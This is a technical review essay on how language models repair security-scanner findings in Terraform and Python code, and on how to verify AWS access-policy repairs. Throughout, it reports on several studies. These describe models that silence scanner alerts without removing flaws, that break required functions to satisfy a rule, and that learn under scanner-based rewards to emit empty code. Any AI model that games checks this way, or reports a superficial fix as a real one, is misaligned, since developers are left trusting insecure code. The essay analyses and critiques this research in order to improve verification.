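The rule is CKV2_AWS_11. According to Alsaid and colleagues, it fires when a statement in an IAM policy has `"*"` as its `Resource` element, which means the permission covers every resource.

Checkov's own index of rules uses that number for a check on network logging, not wildcards in access policies. The rule is titled "Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs" and applies to `aws_vpc`, Terraform's name for a private network inside an Amazon account. Flow logs record the traffic that enters and leaves the network. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Checkov, gives the same meaning to its matching rule, APPSEC2_AWS_11, in the documentation page *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*. The company files the rule under missing logging, rates its severity as low, and recommends adding a flow log to the network.

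The same number and description appear throughout the TerraProbe paper, including the abstract, formal definitions and glossary, so this matters more than a misprint in one table would.

The number may be right and the description wrong. The prompt included the rule's name, so in that case it would have asked the models to turn on flow logging, while the judges checked the repaired policies for wildcards. The judges could then have marked a repair as deceptive even though it did what the rule required.

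This explanation would fit the new findings that nine of Gemini's ten deceptive repairs raised. A flow log often needs a role that allows it to write its records, and the example from Palo Alto Networks includes one. Developers often give such a role a policy that covers every resource, which would add a wildcard to the module and could easily trigger other rules. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why the paper's table of cases describes wildcard policies that existed before the repair.

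The other possibility is that the description is right but has the wrong number attached. Checkov does have rules for IAM policies, and *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of repeated repairs to Terraform code, names CKV_AWS_356, CKV_AWS_111 and CKV_AWS_109 as examples. If Alsaid and colleagues used one of these, their nine verdicts could still be correct, but a reader who ran the rule numbered in their paper would be testing something else.

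The description also has a problem, because a rule that fires on any statement with the resource `"*"` should still have fired after the repairs. Alsaid and colleagues provide a short filter that searches a plan for such statements, and they say it catches all nine cases. Checkov may have missed them because it read the source file, where a variable could hide a wildcard, while the filter reads the finished plan, in which Terraform has already filled in the variables. But the cases they describe individually involve a wildcard in a "nested" position, a policy split into two statements, and a list of actions that was shortened while `"*"` stayed where it was.

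The filter may not have been tested. Alsaid and colleagues say that its success rate follows from their table of cases and required no new experiment. As printed, the filter examines only resources whose type contains `aws_iam_`, so it would skip Amazon's resource type for storage bucket policies. One of the nine cases is described as a bucket policy, so the filter may miss it.

The raw model outputs could settle which explanation is right, since they should show what Checkov originally reported in each of the nine modules. Alsaid and colleagues say their replication package includes these outputs. Until someone checks them, the nine cases can't be used as evidence that models evade a rule about wildcards. Putting a narrow statement beside a broad one is still a possible surface fix, but TerraProbe doesn't establish that models do this often.

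Excluding those nine leaves one deceptive case, in which the model copied a placeholder credential and left the original in place. Even this case is uncertain, because a placeholder may not be a working password.

The discrepancy also affects the paper's two explanations for deceptive fixes. The first is that models learn from public code in which developers have rearranged configurations to satisfy Checkov, and Alsaid and colleagues cite the dominance of CKV2_AWS_11 to support it. The second is that this rule tests syntax when its purpose is to limit permissions. If the rule concerned flow logs, neither explanation has much support.

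Their third explanation is that the prompt did not state the security property. That is plausible whichever rule they used, and it would be easy to test by repeating the repairs with a prompt that states the property. They describe this experiment as future work.

### Problems with the rate and the comparisons

Even if all nine verdicts are correct despite the confusion over the rule, 71.4% is a poor estimate of how often repairs to real projects are deceptive.

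With the scaffolding in place, the judges examined 31 more of Gemini's repairs to real-world modules and found 28 intended fixes, three invalid repairs and no deceptive fixes. That brings the total to 10 deceptive fixes in 45 repairs, or 22%. Alsaid and colleagues treat the scaffolded result as a test of how sensitive the study is to its environment and leave it out of the headline figure. But modules that Terraform could plan without help are not obviously more representative than those that needed scaffolding. The 22% is not a firm estimate either, because 23 of the 68 real-world repairs never reached the judges.

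The comparison with planted defects is weak for a related reason. Alsaid and colleagues conclude from the contrast between 0 of 23 and 10 of 14 that tests with planted defects miss deceptive fixes, but the two sets also contained different rules. CKV2_AWS_11 is not among the rules listed for the planted defects. CKV_AWS_25 and CKV_AWS_382 appear in both sets, and the judges accepted Gemini's repairs for them in both. The contrast could therefore come from one unusual rule rather than from whether the defects were planted.

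Alsaid and colleagues also say that the deceptive fixes passed all five checks, but at most one of Gemini's ten can have done so. The other nine raised new Checkov findings and so failed the second check. This is more encouraging than the paper's result, because a full rescan takes little compute and would have flagged those nine for review. It would also have flagged 10 of the 23 good repairs to planted defects.

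The Terraform study describes this difference in new findings, 90% against 43.5%, as statistically significant, but the reported p-value of 0.015 does not meet the study's own threshold of 0.01. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if none really existed. The usual threshold is 0.05, but the study lowered it because it ran five tests. Recalculating from the counts shows that 0.015 is the one-sided value, which considers only the possibility that deceptive fixes raise more findings. The two-sided value, which allows for a difference in either direction, is 0.021.

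The difference may still be real. Of the 54 repairs that the judges accepted, including those in scaffolded modules, 16 raised new findings, a much lower share than nine of ten. But almost all the deceptive cases involve one rule, so they are closer to one repeated observation than to nine independent ones.

The same small numbers undermine the claim that deceptive fixes are "systemic" across models. The judges counted ten deceptive fixes for Gemini, nine for GPT-4o and eight for Claude, each out of 14 real-world repairs. Alsaid and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the pattern doesn't depend on the model. But with 14 cases each, only a very large difference would have been significant. If another model had produced four deceptive fixes to Gemini's ten, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study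 could therefore have missed a model that was less than half as likely to produce deceptive fixes.

Some of the figures for the other two models can't be right. The paper reports that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes and 85.7% of Claude's eight raised new findings, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of fixes. The percentages for the fifth check imply 41 comparable plans for GPT-4o and 45 for Claude, but the paper reports 37 judged repairs for each and doesn't explain what happened to the rest.

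The reference list contains errors too. Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) wrote *GenSIaC*, a study of how to make models generate more secure configurations, but TerraProbe credits it to "M. Aldegheri et al." and gives it a different title. Such mistakes don't show that the main result is wrong, but they make it easier to believe that the wrong rule number went unnoticed.

### An earlier study of Terraform repairs

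*Repairing Infrastructure-as-Code using Large Language Models* (Low, Cheh and Chen, 2024), presented at a security conference that October, examined whether AI repairs to Terraform fixed the flaws as well as clearing the scanner's alarms. According to the summary in TerraProbe, the researchers ran GPT-4 in two passes on deliberately vulnerable configurations. This removed 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but 20.4% of the apparent successes either broke Terraform's schema or didn't address the actual misconfiguration.

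If the summary is accurate, the gap between passing the scanner and fixing the flaw was already visible with a model from 2023. The 20.4% combines broken repairs with those that missed the flaw, so it is not directly comparable with TerraProbe's 71.4% or the recalculated 22%. Given the errors elsewhere in TerraProbe, anyone using these figures should take them directly from Low and colleagues.

### What survives

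The layered design is worth keeping because a single success rate hides why a repair failed. Reporting each check separately shows whether the finding remained, the file was invalid, Terraform could not plan it or the flaw was still there. Anyone repeating the study could improve it with a few changes. The second check should count only new findings. Terraform should plan the original module before the repaired one, so that a missing component doesn't count against the model. The judges need a category for partial fixes and, for each rule, a security property that someone has compared with the scanner's documentation.

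Alsaid and colleagues recommend that companies accept a repair only if Terraform can produce a plan for it. This would stop some broken repairs, but it can't catch any deceptive fixes, because under their definition every deceptive fix has a valid plan. To catch those, someone has to examine what the planned configuration allows, either by reading it or with a tool that compares the permissions before and after the repair.

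TerraProbe is a reasonable source for the five checks and for the definition of security intent. Its 83.3% clearance rate is also usable as a result for one older model with a minimal prompt. The 71.4% figure should not be cited as the rate at which AI repairs leave flaws in place, and neither should 22%, since both depend on the same nine cases.

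## What happens when scanner alerts are fed back to the model

Alsaid and colleagues gave each model one attempt and no feedback. Many repair tools instead return the scanner's alerts to the model and let it try again. This should help if the alerts point to real flaws and the model can fix them, but it also gives the model more chances to make an edit that stops the alert without removing the flaw.

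Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways of passing scanner findings to a model. Their models wrote new programs rather than repairing existing ones, but the cycle was the same as in a repair tool, where the scanner flags a line and the model replaces it. They assessed the security of the finished programs independently of the scanners that guided the models, so the study can show how far a scanner's results differ from that assessment.

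In the study, three models with publicly available weights wrote Python programs for three benchmarks. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which is newer and larger still.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What decides whether a program is secure | How findings relate to the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | Scanners rarely flag the solutions |
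| BaxBench | 84 | Live attacks on the running server | The most common finding contradicts the task |
| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model acting as judge | The benchmark's developers chose tasks whose solutions scanners flag |

On RiskyPy, the judge also decided whether each program worked. Across 50 programs, its security verdicts matched one experienced engineer's on 74% and another's on 72%, while the two engineers agreed with each other on only 66%.

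### Five feedback strategies

Suppose a model is writing a program that reads an uploaded XML file and has just written the line that loads Python's standard XML parser. Semgrep flags the line because malicious files can exploit that parser, for example to exhaust the computer's memory. The next step depends on the strategy.

In *Comment*, the model is told beforehand to write a short comment before each block of code saying what the block will do. Semgrep runs after every completed line. When it flags the parser, the software running the experiment stops the model and deletes everything after the latest such comment. It then adds a new comment, "I will avoid this issue", followed by Semgrep's message, and the model continues from there.

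*Steering* also interrupts the model, but it deletes only the flagged line and anything after it. It adds the finding to the prompt, along with a recommendation, such as using a safer parser, that another model wrote beforehand for that scanner rule. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same finding comes back, the model starts the program again from the beginning. After five interruptions, the model finishes the program without the scanner.

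*FDSP* uses Bandit's feedback only after the program is complete. The model receives a Bandit report, explains it in its own words, proposes several fixes and rewrites the program with each of them. This repeats until Bandit reports no issues or five rounds have passed. Lunghi and colleagues also ran a version with Semgrep instead of Bandit.

*PromSec* uses a separate neural network to alter a graph of the program's structure, and the model rewrites the code to match the altered graph. The model never receives the report from the scanner, Bandit, which only scores the results and determines when to stop.

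In *Self-Refine*, the model criticises its own program without a scanner and revises it until it has no more criticisms or reaches the round limit. This strategy serves as a control because it shows how much revision alone improves a program.

### Fewer findings but rarely more secure programs

RiskyPy should be the most favourable benchmark for feedback, since scanners flag most of its programs. The table compares four strategies with no guidance. The first number in each cell is the percentage-point change in the share of programs that worked and had no scanner findings. The second is the percentage-point change in the share that worked and that the judge rated secure.

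| Strategy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / **+11.9** |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / **+13.7** |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |

All 12 increases in working programs with no scanner findings are statistically significant. Only two of the 12 changes in programs that are both working and secure are significant increases (in bold), both with DeepSeek.

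The lack of a significant increase is weak evidence by itself, because a study with 73 tasks and a judge that makes mistakes could easily miss a moderate improvement. But the estimates don't suggest that it missed one with the Qwen models. Across the whole table, the share of working and secure programs fell in seven comparisons and stayed the same in one.

The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did for Qwen2.5-72B with the Semgrep version of FDSP. The model attempted each of the 73 tasks three times, producing 219 programs. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Lunghi and colleagues report.

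| Programs | No guidance | FDSP with Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 181 (82.6%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Working, with no findings | 42 (19.2%) | 107 (48.9%) |
| Working and secure | 76 (34.7%) | 66 (30.1%) |
| Working and insecure, with no findings | 20 | 41 to 55 |

According to the judge, the number of good programs fell by ten with FDSP, a change too small to be statistically significant. Based only on the scanner and whether the programs worked, the number appeared to more than double.

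The last row counts the programs that a scanner-based check would wrongly accept. After FDSP, 107 working programs had no findings but only 66 working programs were secure, so at least 41 of the 107 were insecure. At most 55 were, because only 55 working programs were insecure in total. Even at the lower limit, the number at least doubled.

Lunghi and colleagues take the gap between the measures as a sign that optimising against a scanner can make flaws harder to see without fixing them. That is probably part of the explanation, but false alarms also contribute. The scanner flagged 54 of the 76 secure programs that the model wrote without guidance. A harmless rewrite that clears such a false alarm adds a program to the second row of the table but doesn't change the third. The gap therefore can't be used to count flaws that were hidden rather than fixed.

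Feedback did help DeepSeek. The share of its programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4% with Steering and to 66.2% with FDSP using Bandit, even though Steering lowered the share that worked from 96.3% to 82.2%. But Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its own work without scanner alerts, reached 63.5%, so much of the improvement apparently didn't require a scanner.

Steering's main advantage over Self-Refine was that it used fewer output tokens (the fragments in which a model writes text). It used 1.7 times as many as unguided generation, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine. But it took nearly ten times as long as unguided generation because the scanner ran after every line.

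### Missed flaws and false alarms

Feedback can only address what the scanner reports, and on SecEvalPlus the scanners reported very little. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote 102 working programs without guidance, and 89 of them failed at least one security test. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged five of the 89, or 5.6%, and the share was lower for the other two models. Fixing every finding perfectly would have left more than 94% of the insecure programs unchanged. Many of the weaknesses in this benchmark have no recognisable code pattern for a rule to match.

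On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure working programs, but they also flagged most of the secure ones. Of the flagged working programs, 39% to 52% were secure, depending on the model. For DeepSeek, 47.6% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all its working programs, so a finding was almost no help in telling whether a program had a flaw. On BaxBench, attackers could exploit 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged applications and 41.0% of all its working ones.

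Even these figures may overstate the scanners' accuracy, because a finding counts as correct if the program has any flaw, even one unrelated to the flagged line. But Lunghi and colleagues used standard rules without adapting them to the tasks, and they left out slower data-flow scanners such as CodeQL, which might have done better.

### When a finding contradicts the task

The conflict described earlier occurs in BaxBench, where the task requires the server to listen on every network interface and Semgrep has a rule against this. Steering included an explicit instruction to put the task first. The rule interrupted the model in 83 cases where the program written without guidance had worked, and the models kept the required setting in only four of them. Lunghi and colleagues call this behaviour *overcompliance*.

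With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that both worked and resisted the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. FDSP with Bandit broke far more applications by rewriting the network address. Only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications still worked, and none of the Qwen models' applications did.

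Developers often ignore findings they consider irrelevant, which at least leaves the code working. A model that changes code to satisfy the same finding can cause a failure that nobody notices until much later. For example, if the model changes a server to accept connections only from the machine it runs on, the server may pass every test a developer runs on that machine and then fail once it is deployed.

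The models didn't always remove the behaviour that the scanner flagged. Semgrep has a rule against requesting web addresses that a program computes while it runs, but many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the requests in 53.4% of these cases. The size of the edit may matter, though the study did not test this explanation. Changing a network address takes a few characters and leaves the program looking complete, whereas removing a download takes away something the user asked for.

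### What became of individual findings

Lunghi and colleagues also examined what happened each time a Semgrep rule interrupted Steering. They compared the finished program with the one the same model had written for that task without guidance, and they assigned the first of these labels that applied:

- *Did nothing*: the rule still flags the program, or the program written without guidance was already secure.
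- *Broke*: the program worked without guidance and no longer does.
- *Already broken*: the program did not work without guidance either.
- *Silenced*: the finding is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure.
- *Solved*: the finding is gone, and the program works and is secure.

A program that triggered two rules appears twice, once for each rule.

| Model | Did nothing | Broke | Already broken | Silenced | Solved | Total |
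|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60 | 24 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 204 | 51 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 320 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 220 | 32 | 10 | 28 | 64 | 354 |

The study's "Silenced" category comes closest to counting surface fixes. It covers 57 of the 780 cases, or about 7%, but most of the other cases offered no opportunity for a surface fix. Comparing it with "Solved" is more useful, because in both groups the original program worked but was insecure, and the new one works and no longer triggers the scanner finding. Someone relying on the scanner would accept both as successful repairs. Of the Silenced and Solved cases combined, Silenced cases make up 28 of 92 for DeepSeek, 20 of 35 for Qwen2.5-72B and 9 of 10 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

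These shares are upper bounds on surface fixes because the security verdict covers the whole program. Suppose the program that reads XML files also saves each upload under a name chosen by the sender, which lets an attacker overwrite other files. If the model switches to a safer parser, it removes the flaw that Semgrep reported, but the case still counts as Silenced because the file names leave the program insecure.

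The results for individual rules suggest that this happened often. The XML rule accounts for 34 of the 57 Silenced cases, and about 15% of its cases are Silenced, compared with 4% for all other rules combined. But replacing the parser is normally a real fix, and it is hard to think of a common cosmetic edit that would satisfy the rule. Unrelated flaws in the same programs are a more likely explanation, though only reading the programs could confirm this. The upper bound also holds only if the security verdicts are correct. If a surface fix passed both the scanner and the RiskyPy judge, the case would count as Solved.

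The "Broke" label can undercount the programs that Steering broke. Lunghi and colleagues describe its rate as an upper bound too, because they blame every rule that interrupted a program if the program stops working. But they check for "Did nothing" first, so a secure program that Steering broke counts as "Did nothing". On BaxBench, DeepSeek's working applications fell from 166 to 121 out of 252 with Steering, a net loss of 45, yet only 32 of its cases across all three benchmarks are labelled "Broke". Anyone who reuses these labels could avoid this undercount by checking for broken programs first.

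### Repeated repair loops

A loop that runs until the scanner reports nothing puts more pressure on the model than a single warning does. The clearest example in the study is FDSP, which produces several candidates in each round and, in the version Lunghi and colleagues ran, returns the one with the fewest findings. The table compares FDSP with Steering on RiskyPy. Each cell gives the result for Steering, then the result for FDSP with Semgrep.

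| Model | Flagged by Semgrep | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 30.1% / 1.4% | 57.5% / 46.6% | 28.8% / 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.4% / 9.6% | 62.6% / 55.3% | 30.6% / 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 31.1% / 19.2% | 82.2% / 71.7% | 64.4% / 61.6% |

FDSP cleared more findings with every model, but fewer programs worked, and the number that were both working and secure did not increase. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B it cleared nearly all findings, but 52% of the resulting programs had no Semgrep findings and did not work. PromSec did even worse with that model, with only 1.4% of its RiskyPy programs working. Lunghi and colleagues had to train part of PromSec themselves, so the original system might perform better.

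Steering and FDSP differ in more than how persistently they retry, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. FDSP with Bandit also gave DeepSeek its best result on RiskyPy, so loops are not always harmful. A better experiment would run the same strategy for one, two, three or more rounds and measure security after each. Lunghi and colleagues report results only for the finished programs, so their data can't show whether security improves in early rounds and declines in later ones.

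### Scanner verdicts as a training reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to satisfy the scanner without removing the flaw. A trick used in a repair loop affects one program, but a model rewarded for that trick during training becomes more likely to use it in every program it writes afterwards.

Models trained on scanner feedback first learned to avoid alerts by writing no code. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with verdicts from Amazon's scanner CodeGuru, and the model learned that an answer without code always counted as secure. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in early experiments with their own data-flow scanner. Their model produced empty programs or programs containing only comments.

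Liu and colleagues gave the full reward on a security task only if the answer contained code and CodeGuru raised no serious finding. A refusal without code earned 0.8, because the training data also included malicious requests that the model should refuse. Separate coding tasks with tests were meant to keep the model's programs working. Requiring code keeps empty answers from earning the full reward, but the reward on security tasks doesn't depend on whether the code does what the user asked.

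Yao and colleagues tested each program on the same task that the scanner judged. Their reward is a weighted average:

*r* = *α* × *r*(quality) + (1 − *α*) × *r*(function)

Here *r*(quality) is 1 if the scanner reports nothing and 0 otherwise, *r*(function) is the share of tests the program passes, and *α* sets the balance between them. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

To measure each part's contribution, the researchers trained models on the scanner's verdict alone and on tests alone. With only the scanner's verdict, their smallest model produced programs with no scanner findings for 92.7% of the tasks in one benchmark, but only 7.3% of its programs worked. With the combined reward, 79.9% had no findings and 58.5% worked. On a benchmark of database queries, the largest model's share of programs without findings fell from 88.2% to 5.9% when the reward depended only on tests.

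Tests can also reward wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined two collections of programming tasks and asked a model to find patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct patch. In one measurement, the model appeared to succeed on 14 tasks, or 28.6%, but on three of them only the correct patch passed, which leaves 11 tasks, or about 22%. Such tests will still catch many broken repairs, but a model can learn to pass them with a wrong patch.

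No study that trained a model on a scanner's verdicts counted surface fixes, and Yao and colleagues could not have detected them with their main measure. The same scanner supplied the reward and graded the finished models, so an edit that passed it in training without removing the flaw would have improved the final score. Both of their security benchmarks included security tests for every task, which could have provided an independent check. Yao and colleagues used these tests as an alternative reward and graded the resulting models with the scanner too. The models trained on the scanner scored higher, as one would expect, but they also wrote more working programs.

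The results from Liu and colleagues are more informative because they include other measures of security. On CodeLMSec, which uses the CodeQL scanner to look for insecure code, their 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.6% to 54.7% after it studied examples of security rules, and then to 98.4% after reinforcement learning. On CWEval, which runs the programs to test them, the score rose from 48.0% to 52.0% after the model studied the examples and did not change after reinforcement learning.

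Surface fixes would produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that the model made any. The benchmarks contain different tasks, and every CWEval score in this comparison is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the Python part has only 25 tasks. If so, the rise from 48.0% to 52.0% amounts to one program. A high CodeLMSec score can also mean little. Liu and colleagues report that SafeCoder, an older training method, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but only 20.0% on CWEval, and they attribute much of its apparent security to refusing requests.

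Wu and colleagues, who replaced the scanner with a trained detector, provide the best evidence that this kind of training can produce real improvements. They graded the finished models with checks that were separate from the detector. On CyberSecEval, which Liu and colleagues say relies on pattern matching, the share of secure programs rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for three models. On CWEval, it rose by 9, 5 and 1 points. If the models had mainly learned edits that fooled the detector, all three CWEval scores should have barely moved.

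The improvement in usable programs was smaller. A combined CWEval score, which counts security only to the extent that the program also works, rose by 3.9 and 1.4 points for two of the models and fell by 0.9 for the third. Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to test their effects. The term for similarity to the original program's syntax tree helped keep programs working but slightly reduced security. Removing it raised security by 2.0 points and lowered functionality by 5.6.

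These studies and *SecureCodeRL* all trained models to write new code. *SecureCodeRL*'s competitive-programming tasks mostly involve reading input and printing an answer, so Bandit has little to flag. Researchers seem to prefer other rewards for training models to repair flaws. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes systems that reward similarity to a known correct patch or use a trained model as judge, because reliable test results are often unavailable. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) rejects language models as judges because even strong ones struggle to tell vulnerable code from its patched version. It rewards equivalence in syntax and meaning instead. Similarity rewards avoid the scanner's blind spots, but when the correct patch is short, a superficial fix could score nearly as well as a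 real one.

### Which findings to pass on, and what to say with them

Lunghi and colleagues recommend giving the model only findings that have a local, unambiguous fix, such as replacing one XML parser with another. The evidence for this is limited. DeepSeek solved 30 of its 99 XML cases and broke two, but Qwen2.5-72B solved nine and broke six, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved none. DeepSeek did best on the rule against `eval`, even though fixing a violation usually requires restructuring the program. It solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none, whereas Qwen2.5-72B solved two of 63 and broke 23.

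A model's record on a particular rule is therefore a better guide than the type of fix. A company can build this record by running the model on a few dozen findings for each common rule and counting the flaws it removes and the programs it breaks, checking both without the scanner. Published results are of limited help because only 11 of the 225 Semgrep rules interrupted Steering, and only six did so at least ten times for any model. Semgrep's severity ratings don't help either. The XML rule and the rule against `shell=True` have the same severity, but with the `shell=True` rule, Steering broke more programs than it fixed on all three models.

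Findings that contradict the task should be filtered out before they reach the model, since telling models to ignore them failed in 79 of 83 cases. The filter needs information that the scanner doesn't have, such as whether a server will run in a container and must accept outside connections. A person should still see the filtered findings, because a mistake in the filter could hide a real flaw. As an alternative, Lunghi and colleagues suggest requiring the model to either fix a finding or explain why the specification requires the flagged behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a model might learn to give plausible excuses.

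If the tool runs in a loop, it should test the program's required functions after every round and return to the last working version if any fail. A low limit on the number of rounds also seems sensible, although no study has established what it should be. Any finding that remains at the limit should go to a developer, because forcing the model to clear it risks a superficial fix or a broken repair.

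Stating the security property in the prompt would also make sense. For the storage policy in the opening example, the prompt could say that the application must be able to read reports but not delete or overwrite them. This would give the model a reason to treat `s3:?*` as no better than `s3:*`. Whether this reduces surface fixes is untested. Lunghi and colleagues did not include a strategy that gave the model only security instructions.

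The evidence on more informative prompts is indirect and mixed. Steering gives the model a recommendation with each finding, whereas Comment passes on only the scanner's message. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek wrote working, secure programs for 64.4% of tasks with Steering and 45.7% with Comment, but both Qwen models did slightly better with Comment. The strategies also differ in how much code they delete and where they put the warning. When Yao and colleagues asked for maintainable code in the prompt, the share of their largest model's programs that passed a type checker rose from 15.8% to 23.1%, while training raised it to 92.3%. Belozerov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not consistently warn about vulnerable code unless the prompt asked about security.

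A direct test would give a model the same scanner findings with and without the security property, then attack both sets of repairs in ways the prompt did not mention. It should also check that the application still performs its required functions, because a model that overcomplies with a scanner might also overcomply with a security property and stop the application from reading the reports at all.

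## How to check a repair to an access policy

Access policies are easier to check than program code because they contain no loops or other program logic. A policy only determines which *requests* succeed. A request combines a *principal* (the user or program making the request), an action, a resource, and circumstances such as the sender's network address. A reviewer can therefore compare the sets of requests that two policies allow, even if the policies are worded differently.

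### The procedure

The check uses four sets:

- *Before* contains every request that the application could make successfully under the old policy.
- *After* contains every request that it can make successfully under the repaired policy.
- *Needed* contains the requests that the application must be able to make.
- *Forbidden* contains the requests that the security property rules out.

A repair passes if

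needed ⊆ after ⊆ before, and after ∩ forbidden = ∅

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ means "the overlap with", and ∅ is the empty set. In words, the repaired policy must allow everything the application needs, nothing that the old policy refused, and nothing forbidden. The steps are:

1. Write the security property and turn it into a set of forbidden requests.
2. List the requests that the application needs, including rare ones such as those of a yearly job.
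3. Work out the effective permissions before and after the repair, using every policy that applies and not only the edited file.
4. Check that the repair allows nothing new.
5. Check that it allows nothing forbidden.
6. Check that it still allows everything needed. Then run the application under the new policy and try a few forbidden requests, using test files in case one succeeds.

Step 4 has exceptions. If the finding is about missing network logs, the repair may have to give the logging service permission to write them. The reviewer should then approve each newly allowed request individually. The old policy may also have refused something the application needs, so no repair can satisfy needed ⊆ after ⊆ before.

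### A thousand requests

Suppose S3 had only 20 actions, and the company from the opening example had 50 *buckets*, the containers in which S3 stores files. The web application could then make 20 × 50 = 1,000 different requests. It needs two of them, `s3:ListBucket` and `s3:GetObject` on the bucket with the monthly reports, to list the files and read them. The security property is "the web application can do nothing else in S3", so the other 998 requests are forbidden. (The real S3 has many more actions and treats a bucket and its files as separate resources.)

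The scanner still flags any policy that contains the text `s3:*`.

| Policy | Requests allowed | Text rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s3:*` on every bucket (original) | 1,000 | Flags | Flaw present |
| All 20 actions listed by name, on every bucket | 1,000 | Accepts | Surface fix |
| Every action except `s3:DeleteBucket`, on every bucket | 950 | Accepts | Partial fix |
| The two needed actions, on every bucket | 100 | Accepts | Partial fix |
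| The two needed actions, on the reports bucket | 2 | Accepts | Verified fix |
| The two needed actions, on the wrong bucket | 2 | Accepts | Broken repair |
| `s3:*` on every bucket, with two denials | 2 | Flags | Verified fix |
| No statements | 0 | Accepts | Broken repair |

The text rule accepts six of the seven repairs, and only one of those six is a verified fix. It flags the other verified fix, which looks like this in simplified notation:

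```
Allow  s3:*                                    on every bucket
Deny   all but s3:GetObject and s3:ListBucket  on every bucket
Deny   s3:*                                    on all but the reports bucket
```

The first denial removes 18 × 50 = 900 requests and the second removes 20 × 49 = 980. Both denials cover 18 × 49 = 882 of the same requests, so together they remove 900 + 980 − 882 = 998. The two needed requests remain, although the text `s3:*` now appears twice.

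All seven repairs satisfy after ⊆ before, because the original policy allowed everything. A reviewer who checked only for new access would accept them all. Checking that the forbidden requests are denied rules out the policies that allow 1,000, 950 and 100 requests. The empty policy passes both checks and fails only because the application can no longer read its reports.

In this example, the forbidden set covers everything the application doesn't need, so the check for new access is redundant. Real accounts have hundreds of services, and few people will think to forbid every harmful action in all of them. In those accounts, the check for new access catches additions that nobody anticipated.

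Commercial scanners have similar gaps. Datadog, a monitoring and security company, documents a rule that flags policies allowing the action `*` on the resource `*`. One of its examples of compliant code allows `*` on `arn:aws:s3:::*`, which means every S3 action on every bucket. In the toy account, that policy would allow all 1,000 requests. Judging by its title, Checkov's rule CKV_AWS_49 should flag the same example, because it prohibits `*` as a statement's actions regardless of the resource.

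### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that runs S3, refuses every request by default. Since a denial overrides any allow statement, whatever their order, the permissions in a single policy are:

allowed = (everything that any allow statement covers) − (everything that any deny statement covers)

A statement covers a request if the request matches one of the statement's principals, one of its actions, one of its resources and all of its conditions. A condition might require that the request come from the company's own network.

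Text comparison fails here because the effect of a word depends on what surrounds it. `NotAction` is a good example. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains that this element matches every action except those listed, and gives this statement:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"NotAction": "s3:DeleteBucket",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::*"
```

The statement allows every S3 action except the one it names, although the text `s3:*` appears nowhere in it. The policy with 950 requests in the table works this way. With `"Effect": "Deny"`, the same `NotAction` element would block everything except deleting a bucket, and would not grant permission for that either. `NotResource`, which AWS documents separately, does the same for resources. The security company Trend Micro has a rule against combining `Allow` with `NotAction`, but a scanner needs a separate rule for each such construction.

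Dropping a condition from a policy can cause similar trouble. In one AWS example, a policy lets each user start and stop only the servers labeled with that user's name. A new version allows the same two actions but omits the condition, so each user can start and stop other people's servers too. A reviewer who compared only the lists of actions would see no difference.

An even smaller edit can make a resource public. Two policies for a message queue both let anyone send a message if it comes from a particular source. One uses the operator `ArnEquals` and the other uses `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`. The second is also satisfied when the request has no source, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

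Several policies usually apply to the same request. AWS (2025), in *How AWS enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*, lists the types and the order in which it consults them. An application normally acts through a *role*, an identity that a program takes on to obtain permissions. Within one account, the calculation for a role is roughly:

effective permissions = ((identity ∪ resource) ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organisation) − denied

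Here ∪ means that a request in either set counts. The terms are:

- *identity*: what the policies attached to the role allow
- *resource*: what policies attached to the bucket or other resource allow that role to do
- *boundary*: an optional upper limit on the role's permissions
- *session*: an optional limit that applies while a program is using the role
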